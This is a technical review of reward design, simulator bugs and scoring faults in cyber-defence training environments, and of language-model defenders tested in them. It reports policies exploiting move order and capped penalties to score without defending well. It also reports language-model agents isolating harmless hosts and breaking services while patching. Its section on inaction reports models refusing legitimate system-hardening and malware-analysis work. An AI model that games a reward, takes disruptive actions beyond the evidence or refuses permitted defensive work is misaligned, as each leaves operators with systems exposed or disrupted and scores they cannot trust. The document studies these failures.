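| Action | Original reward | Proactive, version 1 | Proactive, version 2 |
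|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, then −1 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, then +2 per step | −5, then −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, then −2 per step | −10 |

The agent's best choice depends only on the differences in reward between actions. Under the original reward, placing a decoy scores 20 points less than waiting. In version 1 it scores 25 points more, before counting the recurring rewards. In version 2 the immediate rewards are equal, and the decoy adds half a point on each later step. The language model therefore removed the incentive to wait in both versions, and in version 1 replaced it with an incentive to place decoys whether or not they were useful.

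Mukherjee and colleagues trained a PPO defender for each combination of version and attacker setting. The three settings, called baseline, stealthy and aggressive, assign different values to the attacker's moves. With the aggressive values, the version 1 agent placed decoys on 39.5% of its steps before the attacker first did damage, and the version 2 agent on 22.4%. With the stealthy values, the shares were 35.1% and 34.2%. Penalising inaction did not produce constant activity, even when each decoy earned 20 points. Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain why the version 1 agents placed so few decoys, but a limit on decoys or incomplete training could be the reason.

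The defence was judged by how long the attacker took to do damage. The table gives the number of steps that this time exceeded in 95% of episodes.

| Values given to the attacker's moves | Original reward | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The defender that could wait without penalty did best with the baseline values, and Version 2 did best with the other two sets of values. The attacker followed the same script in all nine cases, and "stealthy" and "aggressive" describe only how the reward valued the attacker's moves during training. The table therefore compares nine rewards against one attacker, so it doesn't support Mukherjee and colleagues' recommendation to switch defenders according to the type of attacker.

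The differences are also uncertain, because each figure comes from the worst two or three of 50 episodes. The study changed the penalties for inaction and for decoys together, so it cannot separate their effects. A better test would have kept the original 20-point penalty for a decoy and added only the penalty for waiting. The results do suggest that rewarding activity is a poor substitute for rewarding defence, since version 1 agents placed more decoys than version 2 agents in all three settings but never delayed the attacker for longer.

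## Simulator faults that policies exploit or are misled by

The failures described so far could occur in simulators that worked exactly as documented. Real cyber gyms also have bugs, undocumented rules and unrealistic simplifications, which can distort results in three ways:

- An exploited fault gives a policy reward that it has not earned by defending well.
- A training fault gives the agent false information about what its actions did, so it learns less or learns the wrong thing.
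- A scoring fault changes the number that researchers publish but not the defence that produced it.

A simulator fault can make a degenerate strategy rewarding only if a policy exploits it. Most of the documented faults are in training or scoring, and they mislead agents or readers without benefiting any policy.

### Undoing an intrusion before the reward is computed

In the standard versions of Yawning Titan and CAGE 2, the defender moves last in each step, so an intrusion that it undoes in the same step does not affect the reward. The observation at the end of the step also omits the intrusion, so the defender cannot reliably tell a step with no attack from one in which it undid an attack.

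Bates and colleagues designed the ground truth score to count these intrusions. For each step t, it is

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

where m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step, after the first side has moved, and m_end is the number after both sides have moved. For example, if the attacker raises the number of compromised nodes to three and the defender restores one, the reward depends on two nodes but the ground truth score is three. The score requires the simulator's true state, so researchers can use it to evaluate agents in a gym but not on a real network.

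The reward and the ground truth score differ most for the Yawning Titan agents that restore a node on every step. The sparse positive reward gives one point for each step that ends with a clean network, and these agents earned 100 points in 100 steps. But their average ground truth score was 0.90, because the attacker held a node at some point in about nine steps out of ten.

This is an exploited fault, because the agents earn all 100 points even though the attacker enters the network about 90 times per episode. Fixing the reward would probably not change their behaviour, though, because 0.90 is already the best possible score for a defender that moves second. If the agents earned a point only when the network stayed clean for the whole step, they would earn about 10 points instead of 100, and they would still have to undo every attack to earn them. The fault therefore hides a risk that this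 defender cannot avoid, since an intruder on a real network might need only that brief access to copy a password file.

Bates and colleagues also trained agents with the defender moving first, and with a "random" order. In the random order, chance decides which side moves first at the start of the episode, and the order then switches at each step, so the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond. The table shows average ground truth scores for PPO agents that could place decoys, across networks of 2 to 50 nodes.

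| Training reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Dense negative | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

Agents trained with every reward did worse when the order of moves was random, but only part of the increase in compromised nodes was unavoidable. If the defender has no decoys and restores perfectly, the attacker holds an average of 1.8 nodes before the defender can act on steps where the attacker moves first, because it has also just moved at the end of the previous step. On the other steps it holds 0.9. The average across all steps is 1.35, which matches the score of the sparse positive agents on a ten-node network without decoys.

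Most of the remaining increase seems to come from poor learning on large networks. On 50 nodes with decoys, the sparse positive agents averaged 26.98 compromised nodes, but the best of the 25 runs averaged 0.94. Agents trained with the same reward and DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, averaged 1.42 across all network sizes. PPO therefore often failed to learn a good defence that was available.

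Each agent was trained and tested with the same order of moves, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that has learned to rely on moving last would perform without that advantage. Testing this would be the most direct way to measure how much the agent depends on the fault.

In CAGE 2, the defender moves last in each step, so a Restore cancels an escalation made on the same step. However, according to the developer guide copied on Ecosyste.ms, neither a Restore nor a new decoy stops an exploit on the same step. CAGE 2 penalises only administrator access, so a Restore on the same step as the escalation avoids the penalty for a compromised host.

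### Policies fitted to one network and two attackers

CAGE 2 defenders always protect the same 13 hosts against the same two active attack scripts. A policy can score higher by memorising both, even if that knowledge would be useless elsewhere. In *Beyond CAGE*, researchers at Apple tested this by running their six competition entries on three altered networks without retraining.

The first alteration swapped the names, operating systems and outgoing routes of four user hosts. The second swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers but not their routes. The third only added routes, so that each of the four user hosts led to both of those servers instead of one. The table shows the points lost by four of the entries, summed over runs of 30, 50 and 100 steps against both attackers.

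| Defender | Original network | User hosts swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | 57 | 166 | 172 | 71 |
| Transfer Learning | 70 | 132 | 132 | 88 |
| Tuned PPO | 73 | 95 | 166 | 74 |
| Hierarchical PPO | 120 | 177 | 256 | 117 |

Multi-Ensemble, which chooses actions by a vote among many PPO models, came second in the competition. Its loss roughly tripled on both networks with swapped hosts. Those networks are no harder to defend, since they contain the same machines under different names, and the rule-based Restore defender and a defender that does nothing scored within a few percentage points of their original results.

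The extra losses must therefore come from what the trained policies had learned about particular hosts. Each bit of the observation always refers to the same host, so an agent can learn a separate response for each host without learning what kind of machine it is. Decoys work only on certain operating systems, so a decoy that protected one server may do nothing on the other.

The researchers consider swapped hosts unlikely in practice, because defenders usually know something about each machine. Unknown routes are more plausible, and they lowered scores less. Multi-Ensemble lost about 25% more points with the added routes, and Tuned PPO about 1% more.

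The meander script keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and does not exploit any of them again unless its latest attempt failed, even if the defender has since evicted it. Evicting meander from a host can therefore protect that host for the rest of the episode. T in the break-even rule then becomes all of the remaining time, which makes a Restore far more valuable than it would be against an attacker that comes back.

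RandomMeander removes this restriction, so it attacks known hosts at random and wastes turns on machines it already holds. It is weaker than meander against simple defenders. Over 100 steps, a defender that does nothing lost 794 points to RandomMeander and 972 to meander, while the rule-based Restore defender lost 175 and 193 respectively.

Five of the six trained defenders did worse against RandomMeander. Multi-Ensemble's loss rose from 19 points to 27 and Tuned PPO's from 23 to 38; only Hierarchical PPO improved, from 58 to 42. The policies appear to have exploited a simulator fault, because they had learned to defend against an attacker that never returns to a host it has lost.

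The evidence is not conclusive, because RandomMeander is also less predictable. The scores also do not show whether the defenders had stopped guarding the hosts they cleaned. The damage was limited, and all six still did far better than the simple defenders. By the earlier definition, these policies are overfitted rather than degenerate, since they protect the network against the attackers they trained with.

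### Bugs that gave CAGE 2 agents false information

Emerson and colleagues found several bugs in the original CAGE 2 simulator, which they corrected in CybORG++:

- Some actions did not do what their names suggested. The simulator treated a decoy for Vsftpd, a file-transfer service, as a decoy for the Apache web server. The defender could not remove another decoy, Femitter, once it was in place, and some attacks failed on hosts that should have been vulnerable to them.
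- The reward was inconsistent. The defender should lose points according to which hosts the attacker has exploited, but only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty.
- The observation missed some intrusions. The defender should detect most exploits with a probability of 95%, but the detection rate was much lower on certain hosts.
- The simulator reported every Remove as a success, whether or not it had evicted the attacker.

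Emson and colleagues say that the bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned, but they did not measure how. Faults that affect training are the most likely to have done so. For example, an agent that tries to remove an attacker with full privileges receives a report that the action worked, but keeps losing points for the host. It cannot see why, so it may learn to avoid Remove and use Restore instead.

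The false reports may have discouraged agents from using Remove, which would fit the leading competition entries that restored hosts where Remove would have worked. However, the default agents in MiniCAGE, which does not have this bug, used Remove only about three times per episode, and other features of the game can produce the same behaviour.

The inconsistent reward is the bug that a policy could most easily have exploited. If one kind of exploit carries no penalty, an agent can ignore attackers who use it, or place decoys that leave attackers no other way in. None of the studies discussed here reports a policy that did this, so the bug is better classed as a training fault, because agents trained with it learn that some intrusions are harmless.

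The bugs seem to have had little effect on the best scores. Bates and colleagues (2023) retrained the winning entry on the corrected simulator. Over 100 steps, it lost about 2 points more than the original had against b-line, and about as many as the original against meander. The comparison is rough because the training also differed, but it gives no sign that the original had depended on a bug.

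The developer guide also explains that once the attacker disrupts the operational server, the 10-point penalty applies on every step until the defender restores the server, whether or not the attacker repeats the action. One prompt Restore can therefore save far more than 10 points. The rule is easy to misread because the attack scripts do repeat the action, which suggests that each repetition incurs a new penalty.

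### How CAGE 4 discards a command and charges for it

The most detailed study of these problems is the November 2026 audit of CAGE 4 by Rice and colleagues. They examined KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, which uses a hierarchy of policies. These are the field's reference defenders because their code and trained networks are public. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, but none of the four teams above it released their code and trained networks.

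Rice and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the published results. In their tests, KEEP averaged −191.34 (published: −193.68) and H-MARL averaged −131.34 (published: −129.53). They then recorded what the simulator did at every step and compared it with the commands it had received.

The main problem arises because actions in CAGE 4 take different lengths of time. Suppose an agent sends a Restore, which takes five steps, and then sends another one on the next step:

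1. The simulator accepts the first Restore, and the agent becomes busy.
2. When the second Restore arrives, the simulator checks whether the command is valid. It is, so the simulator returns no error.
3. The simulator stores a new command only if the agent has no action in progress. This agent does, so the simulator discards the command without queuing it, and records the agent's action for that step as Sleep.
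4. The simulator calculates the reward and deducts the cost of every command it received, including the ones it discarded. Restore is the only defensive action with such a cost, which is one point.

An agent that sends Restore on five consecutive steps therefore gets one rebuild and loses five points. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four Restores to an agent that was already restoring a host. Each one lost the team a point without changing what the agent did.

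The simulator discards the extra commands by design. According to the challenge's instructions (its README), agents should wait until their current action has finished, and the maintainers have confirmed that the simulator ignores anything sent before then. But the observation described in the README does not show whether an agent is busy, so an agent built from those instructions has to track how long its own actions take.

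The README's reward tables do not list the one-point charge either. A comment in the code describes it as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. CAGE 4 already penalises downtime through the work that users cannot do, so the team can lose points twice for the same interruption. After a user reported the charge in 2024, the maintainers wrote that they would update the documentation but would probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare. The October 2025 version, which Rice and colleagues audited, still omitted the charge from its reward tables.

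No policy can exploit this fault, because a discarded command never helps the defender and sometimes loses it a point. The fault can affect any agent that acts without checking whether it is busy, including some language-model defenders.

### Learning from actions that never happened

Dudman and Bull had already noticed the discarded commands in 2025. Standard training software requires an agent to choose an action at every step, so a busy agent receives rewards after actions the simulator never carried out. They called this "false experience" and introduced action waiting to prevent it, but did not measure how much the problem affected learning.

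Rice and colleagues compared versions of KEEP trained from scratch with and without its busy check, the code that stops it from sending commands while an agent is busy. They ran four pairs of training runs, and both runs in a pair started with the same neural network and used the same sequence of simulated networks. The table shows the average score for each version when tested with the check switched on.

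| Training updates | Trained with the check | Trained without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 |

The agents without the check learned faster at first but fell behind by 200 updates in all four pairs. Switching the check on for testing did not make up for what they had failed to learn.

This is good evidence of a training fault, but it does not isolate the effect of the false experience. KEEP's check also removes busy steps from the training data and credits rewards earned during an action to the agent's next decision instead of the one that started the action. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference. Four pairs are too few to be sure that the pattern would appear in other runs.

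KEEP's training program also has faults. It creates 25 copies of the simulator with the same random seed, so every training episode starts from the same network layout. It also uses only five of the 25 episodes it generates for each update.

Rice and colleagues corrected the shared seed and continued three of the runs with the busy check to 2,000 updates. The final scores were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, so only one matched the released version of KEEP. Keeping the single layout made the first run's final score about 70 points worse, although it had been ahead at every earlier comparison. Learning from all 25 episodes, with the total number of episodes unchanged, improved that run by about 62 points but made no clear difference to another. The faults can affect scores, but chance differences between training runs are large enough to hide their effects.

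### Different scores for the same defence

Rice and colleagues also switched off the busy checks in the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL without retraining. The table shows the results over 100 episodes against the standard attacker.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost by switching it off | 99.58 | 145.98 |
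| Restores sent to busy agents, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore charge as a share of the loss with the check on | 41.4% | 27.3% |

H-MARL is a clear example of a scoring fault. It carried out the same actions with and without the check on every step of all 100 episodes. The attacker did the same damage and users lost the same amount of work, but the reported loss more than doubled. The penalty for discarded Restores also accounts for essentially all of KEEP's extra loss.

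The Restore charge matters even when the checks work. H-MARL outscores KEEP by 50.89 points, of which 40.3 come from KEEP's more frequent Restores. Charging for a Restore may be reasonable, but readers who rely on the README would not know that most of H-MARL's lead comes from restoring less. Rice and colleagues also designed a harsher attacker that gains full control of hosts sooner and spends more time disrupting them. Against this attacker, the charge makes up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL's.

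HC-MARL, a newer hierarchical defender, has a reported score of −146.2, but the same paper's action counts show about 230 Restores per episode. At a charge of one point each, those Restores alone would lose about 230 points. Either the score leaves out the charge, or the runs that produced it used far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues had not asked HC-MARL's developers which explanation is correct.

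Entrants could also change their scores directly by having their own connecting software alter the rewards it returns to the evaluation script, which adds them up. Rice and colleagues cite a report of this weakness but no case of anyone using it. A policy that only chooses defensive actions could not exploit the weakness.

The policy's randomness is another source of error. The official script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the policy's sampling of actions, so the same command can produce different scores. In one two-episode test, Rice and colleagues got −196.5 the first time and −181 the second.

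KEEP's sampling accounts for an estimated 88.9% of the variation in its episode scores (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%), and differences between the simulated networks account for the rest. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two sets of runs with the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The 51-point difference between KEEP and H-MARL is too large to be explained by sampling. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart, so their order may well be due to chance.

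Removing the randomness from an agent's choice of actions changes how it defends as well as how it is measured. Nyberg and Johnson suggested this approach to prevent accidental shutdowns, but when KEEP always took its most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22, nearly tripling the loss. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states how the agent chose its actions.

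### Better-aimed Restores with a worse score

Scoring faults can also make a better-informed defender look worse. Rice and colleagues added a simple supervisor to KEEP. Whenever a host assigned to an agent was compromised, the supervisor ordered the agent to restore it. Otherwise, KEEP chose the action. The supervisor could see the simulator's true state, so it never mistook a false alarm for an attack.

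A Restore counts as correct here if the attacker was on the host just before the rebuild finished. By this measure, 65.2% of the supervised team's Restores were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's. The supervised team's figure was below 100% because about a third of its completed Restores were KEEP's own choices, made when the supervisor had nothing to restore.

Despite its better aim, the supervised team scored −520.29, 332.97 points worse than KEEP alone, and beat KEEP in only one of 100 episodes. The supervisor sent about 402 Restores per episode, often to busy agents, and only about 74 took effect.

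Rice and colleagues then made the supervisor wait until an agent was free. The team carried out exactly the same actions, but its score improved by 327.4 points. This left it 5.5 points behind KEEP, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Excluding the Restore penalty, the supervised team scored about 31 points more than KEEP, but its additional Restores added about 37 points in penalties. Even with the scoring fault removed, better targeting did not improve the total score at this penalty level.

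The discarded commands had also misled the researchers. In earlier tests against the harsher attacker, they used a version of the supervisor that waited at least 32 steps between commands to the same agent. It recovered 48.7% of the additional loss that this attacker caused KEEP, but only 14.0% of H-MARL's. H-MARL's agents were busy more often and so missed more commands, which made H-MARL seem much harder to supervise than it was. When the supervisor instead waited until an agent was free, it recovered 67.3% of the additional loss for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL.

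The same mistake made decoys look harmful. A rule-based defender that used decoys scored 243.6 points worse under supervision than a similar one without them. Setting up a decoy keeps an agent busy for two steps, so the supervisor's orders to that defender failed more often. The gap fell to 40.7 points once the supervisor waited for busy agents to finish.

The percentage of correct Restores also depends heavily on how "correct" is defined. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the host has triggered an alert since its last clean-up, KEEP's figure rises from 45.6% to 71.6% for the same actions. Many of those alerts are false or out of date. A published table gives 71% for ACDZero, another CAGE 4 defender, and 61% for KEEP, but the ACDZero paper does not explain what counts as correct.

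In their first attempt, Rice and colleagues found that well under 5% of KEEP's Restores were correct. But they had checked each host after the Restore finished, when a successful Restore had already removed the attacker they were looking for.

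## Language-model defenders that contain too much or too little

Most language-model defenders were not trained on the reward used to score them, so its penalties cannot explain why one isolates the wrong server. More likely causes are the model's general training, the wording of the prompt and the choice of tools. The reward still affects whether anyone notices the problem. If it hardly penalises wrongful isolation, a reckless defender scores well, and its strategy is degenerate even though the defender did not learn it from the reward.

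Language-model defenders contain too much mainly through false-positive containment, which means isolating, blocking or resetting something that was not part of the attack. Language models also make the opposite error of leaving a real intrusion alone, and some make both errors.

### OpenSec

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, built a simulator to measure false-positive containment. One language model plays the defender and a second plays the attacker, which moves through five fixed stages, from a phishing email to an attempt to send stolen data out of the network. The defender has 15 steps. It can search logs, open emails and alerts, and use three containment tools to isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account. It finishes by submitting a report.

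The reward has four parts:

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies a detail of the attack correctly | +1 |
| Leaves a detail unknown | −0.5 |
| Contains a correct target | +1 |
| Contains a wrong target | −0.5, up to a limit |
| Fails to contain a target | 0 |
| Uses a detail that the attacker planted, such as a false domain name | −2 |
| Takes a step | −0.1 |

Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each. In the table below, "wrong target" is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. "Evidence first" is the share of containment actions that the model took after fetching trusted evidence about the target. "Wrong target, if it acted" is the "wrong target" figure divided by the share of episodes in which the model contained something.

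| Model | Contained something | Wrong target | Wrong target, if it acted | Evidence first | First containment (step) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

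GPT-5.2 contained something in every episode, which was not itself a mistake because every episode includes a real attack. But when they acted, all four models, including GPT-5.2, found the real threat and usually contained a harmless target as well.

The 82.5% figure counts episodes, not actions. The four models made between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong containments for each correct one, so roughly three in ten were wrong. Barnes (2026) argues in a longer post, *frontier security agents lack restraint*, that an agent with GPT-5.2's error rate creates more incidents than it resolves. That ratio suggests otherwise, although few operators would accept a defender that is wrong so often.

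Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most restrained mainly because it acted less often. In the episodes where it contained something, it hit a wrong target 72% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek and Gemini. In the other 15 episodes, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then submitted a report without containing anything. The attacker reached the final stage in all 15.

Forty episodes are enough to separate GPT-5.2 from Sonnet 4.5 but not to rank the models in between. A rate of 45% from 40 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%. Barnes also lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level used, so some episodes may not be independent.

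The post extends the test to four more models. Two newer Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, contained something in every episode, including a wrong target in 92.5% and 97.5% of episodes, respectively. Newer models have since superseded all eight tested models. Some later studies below test more recent models, but on different tasks, so they do not show whether the newest models still over-contain.

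### Why the models over-contain

Barnes attributes GPT-5.2's choice of wrong targets to prior training. The model repeatedly isolated the host that the scenario uses for movement between machines, and it blocked harmless billing and human-resources domains. It seems to have learned that such targets are often involved in attacks, and to have acted on that without checking. This explanation is plausible because more than 60% of the model's containments came before it had any trusted evidence about the target.

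Barnes also notes that all eight models begin with the same three investigative calls in the same order, and takes this as a sign of memorised procedures. This is weaker evidence, because the simulator has only three investigative tools.

The explanation for Sonnet 4.5's caution is more doubtful. Barnes suggests that the caution may come from Anthropic's constitution, a published document in which the company asks Claude models to put safety first. But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are also Anthropic models, and they had the two highest rates of wrong containment.

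The prompt, the evidence and the test settings may have contributed too. The prompt lists every containment tool and gives examples of how to call it, which could encourage a model to use them. In early versions of the simulator, artefacts lacked realistic information about their source, and models were less willing to contain anything. According to the leaderboard page, OpenSec (2026), the tests set no reasoning options, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did no extended reasoning. Operators who switch reasoning on might get different results.

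Barnes also warns that attackers could plant false evidence to provoke wrongful containment, and found that the most effective kind of planted text misled the four models in 15% to 25% of episodes.

### How trying everything can score well

Barnes acknowledges that a model can get a high reward in OpenSec by containing everything. The reward allows this because missed containment carries no penalty and the total penalty for wrong containment is capped at one point per type of action. Two wrong isolations reach that cap, and each further one reduces the reward by only the 0.1-point step penalty.

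The effect on the break-even rule is large. Suppose the agent has a spare step and believes that a host is part of the attack with probability p. Before the limit, isolating it is worthwhile when

p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0

which means that p must exceed 40%. After two wrong isolations, the condition becomes p − 0.1 > 0, and a 10% chance is enough. The more mistakes the agent has made, the less evidence it needs for the next one. Even if it misuses all three containment tools, it can lose no more than three points for wrong targets.

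In the table, Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong target and the lowest reward, while GPT-5.2 had the most and earned the second-highest reward. Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for missed containment, to measure whether models choose the right targets before asking them to find every one. That choice is reasonable for a measurement, as long as nobody uses the total reward to decide which model to deploy.

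The tested models had not trained on the reward, so none of this explains their behaviour. In a small experiment, Barnes did use the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reinforcement-learning method that scales each part of the reward separately before combining them. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes, including a wrong target in 70% and a correct one in 47.5%. It submitted a report in only 25%.

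Barnes concludes that training made the model act more often but not more accurately, because the model could take the limited penalties and still receive the bonuses. The reward does allow that strategy, but the published comparison is with Sonnet 4.5 rather than with Qwen3-4B before training, so it cannot show what training changed. The low reporting rate also suggests that the model was poorly trained, since a report is the natural way to finish an incident.

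### Patching a server and breaking its services

Actions other than containment can also disrupt a network. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 attack-and-defence contests on the Hack The Box platform. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The platform checked throughout whether each machine's services still worked.

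| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, fully available and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attacker gained access to the opponent | 13 | 28.3% |

Defence succeeded significantly more often than attack when only patching counted, but the advantage disappeared when the defender also had to keep services running. Balassone and colleagues report that defenders often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

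However, patching did not cause all of the lost availability. In the match results, 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing lost availability points, compared with 14 of the 25 that patched something. Teams that patched lost points more often, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance. Some losses may have come from other changes by the defender, from the attacker or from the machine itself. People also sometimes redirected the agents, so the results do not describe fully autonomous defence.

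### A CAGE 4 defender that could not choose to wait

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* tested defenders that were constantly active but cautious. The researchers gave each model the role of a security expert and did not mention the reward or the simulation. They left Sleep out of the list of actions to keep the agent active. The model therefore had to choose an action at every step, even while an earlier one was still running, and the simulator discards commands issued during that time.

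The researchers examined the stated reasons of one agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini model and worked alongside four trained agents for an episode of 500 steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the reasons for its 499 decisions into four groups. In one group of 93 decisions, the agent was trying to find out why a decoy or an analysis had failed. In another group of 101, it was mainly checking whether decoys were in place. So the agent spent almost two-fifths of its decisions following up its own earlier commands. Some of the "failures" may have been commands that the simulator had discarded, but the researchers did not check this.

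The same agent avoided Restore, and the researchers suspect this was because the prompt said that Restore and blocking traffic can disrupt users. Restore is the only defensive action with its own penalty, so the agent's extra commands probably lost it few points directly. The intruders it left in place probably did more harm.

A full team of GPT-4o-mini agents lost an average of 2,547 points across several types of attacker, compared with 493 for a team of trained KEEP agents. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting services, the language-model team did worse than no defence. Each result comes from only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even by the standards of the time. The KEEP agent examined slept often and used Restore sparingly, so scoring well did not require constant activity.

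The design of the software around the model also matters. In that study, each request contained only the current observation and the result of the last action, so the model had no record of its earlier actions. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a running record of open threats and past responses, and tested it on two live training networks. One attacker kept returning with a stolen credential. A defender with fixed rules kept ending the attacker's session, much like the agents that restore one server repeatedly. With the language model added, the system restricted the credential instead.

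### A reward that penalises isolating clean hosts

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison for language models. It uses Cyberwheel with networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. A planner chooses which subnet to defend for the next five steps, and an executor chooses whether to place a decoy there, isolate a host or do nothing. Either part can be a trained PPO policy or a language model with no training on the task.

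The reward penalises collateral disruption. The defender loses 1 point for isolating a host and then 0.1 per step, plus another 10 if the attacker has not compromised that host. It loses 50 if the final attack succeeds and gains 15 for blocking the attacker's movement to another host.

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of six models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of steps on which the attacker gained a new foothold, and the second is the percentage on which it carried out its final attack.

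| Network | PPO for both parts | Language-model planner, PPO executor | Language model for both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hosts | 5.32 / 1.22 | 7.15 / 16.45 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
| 100 hosts | 14.88 / 5.10 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 1.40 / 0.05 |
| 1,010 hosts | 17.95 / 15.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

The language model stopped almost every attack when it chose the individual actions, but it helped much less when it chose only the subnet. On the largest network, three different planners produced identical results, so the PPO executor probably responded very little to their choices. The benefit also depends on the model. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, allowed final attacks on 14.1% of steps on the largest network even when it chose both the subnet and the actions.

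These results do not show how much disruption the defence caused, because Doppalapudi and colleagues report what the attacker achieved but not how many clean hosts the defenders isolated or what total reward they earned. A careful defender and one that cut off half the network could have the same numbers in the table.

The difference would not necessarily show up in the reward either. The recurring penalties are capped at 1.5 points per step for the whole network. With this limit, isolating all 15 hosts of the smallest network would lose at most 315 points over 100 steps, before a scaling factor for acting outside the attacker's subnet. Seven successful final attacks would lose 350. This is a milder form of the one-off penalty problem. A count of wrongly isolated hosts would show whether the language model exploited it, deliberately or not.

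### Agents that stop before the work is finished

On a different task, language models do too little. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of 10 compromised cloud servers, along with alerts and scan results. The agents had to work out what had happened and write a plan to repair the server, but they could not change anything on it. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts, so an agent had to search the disk to find the rest.

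Three language models graded the work against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. "Detection" covers finding a problem, giving evidence for it and identifying its cause, while "planning" covers whether the proposed repair is correct and complete.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
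| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |

Every model did better at detection than at planning. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to repair plans that were incomplete rather than wrong. A typical plan ends a malicious process or deletes a file, but doesn't replace the stolen passwords or block the attacker's outbound connection. The models rarely recommended checking that normal services still worked afterwards. They also followed the alerts and often missed hidden ways for the attacker to return, such as scheduled tasks.

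Safety training can also cause inaction. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten servers, which a malicious software package had infected. Its scores above exclude that server. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. A person can rephrase a request that a model refuses, but an autonomous agent that refuses a task may leave the system exposed.

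SecRespond and OpenSec are hard to compare because each mostly measures one kind of error. OpenSec has no penalty for missing a target. SecRespond's checkpoints mostly concern real problems, so a plan that also shut down healthy services might lose few points. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, includes both cases where the agent must act and ambiguous cases where it must not overreact. It has separate penalties for the two errors.

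### Whether one weakness causes both failures

Under the break-even rule, a defender acts once its estimated probability of compromise passes a threshold. If the estimates are sound, a threshold that is too low leads the defender to contain too much but miss little, and one that is too high does the reverse. A defender that often makes both errors probably has poor estimates, and changing its threshold would mainly exchange one error for the other.

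Sonnet 4.5 fits that description in OpenSec. It took no action in 15 episodes and usually hit a wrong target when it did act. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a clearer example. The study fed a model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run into a simulated response system. One policy immediately isolated any target that the model judged malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed alerts that the model judged benign, and sent the rest to a person. Under the other, a person reviewed everything.

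| | Automatic containment | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to contain | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was faster but stopped about half as many attacks, partly because the model had dismissed real ones as benign. It also took 16 actions a day, of which 2 hit harmless targets. Raising the confidence requirement to 95% reduced these mistakes to 1.3 a day, but could not stop attacks that the model had already dismissed. In this case, the model's poor judgement of evidence contributed to both the missed attacks and the actions against harmless targets.

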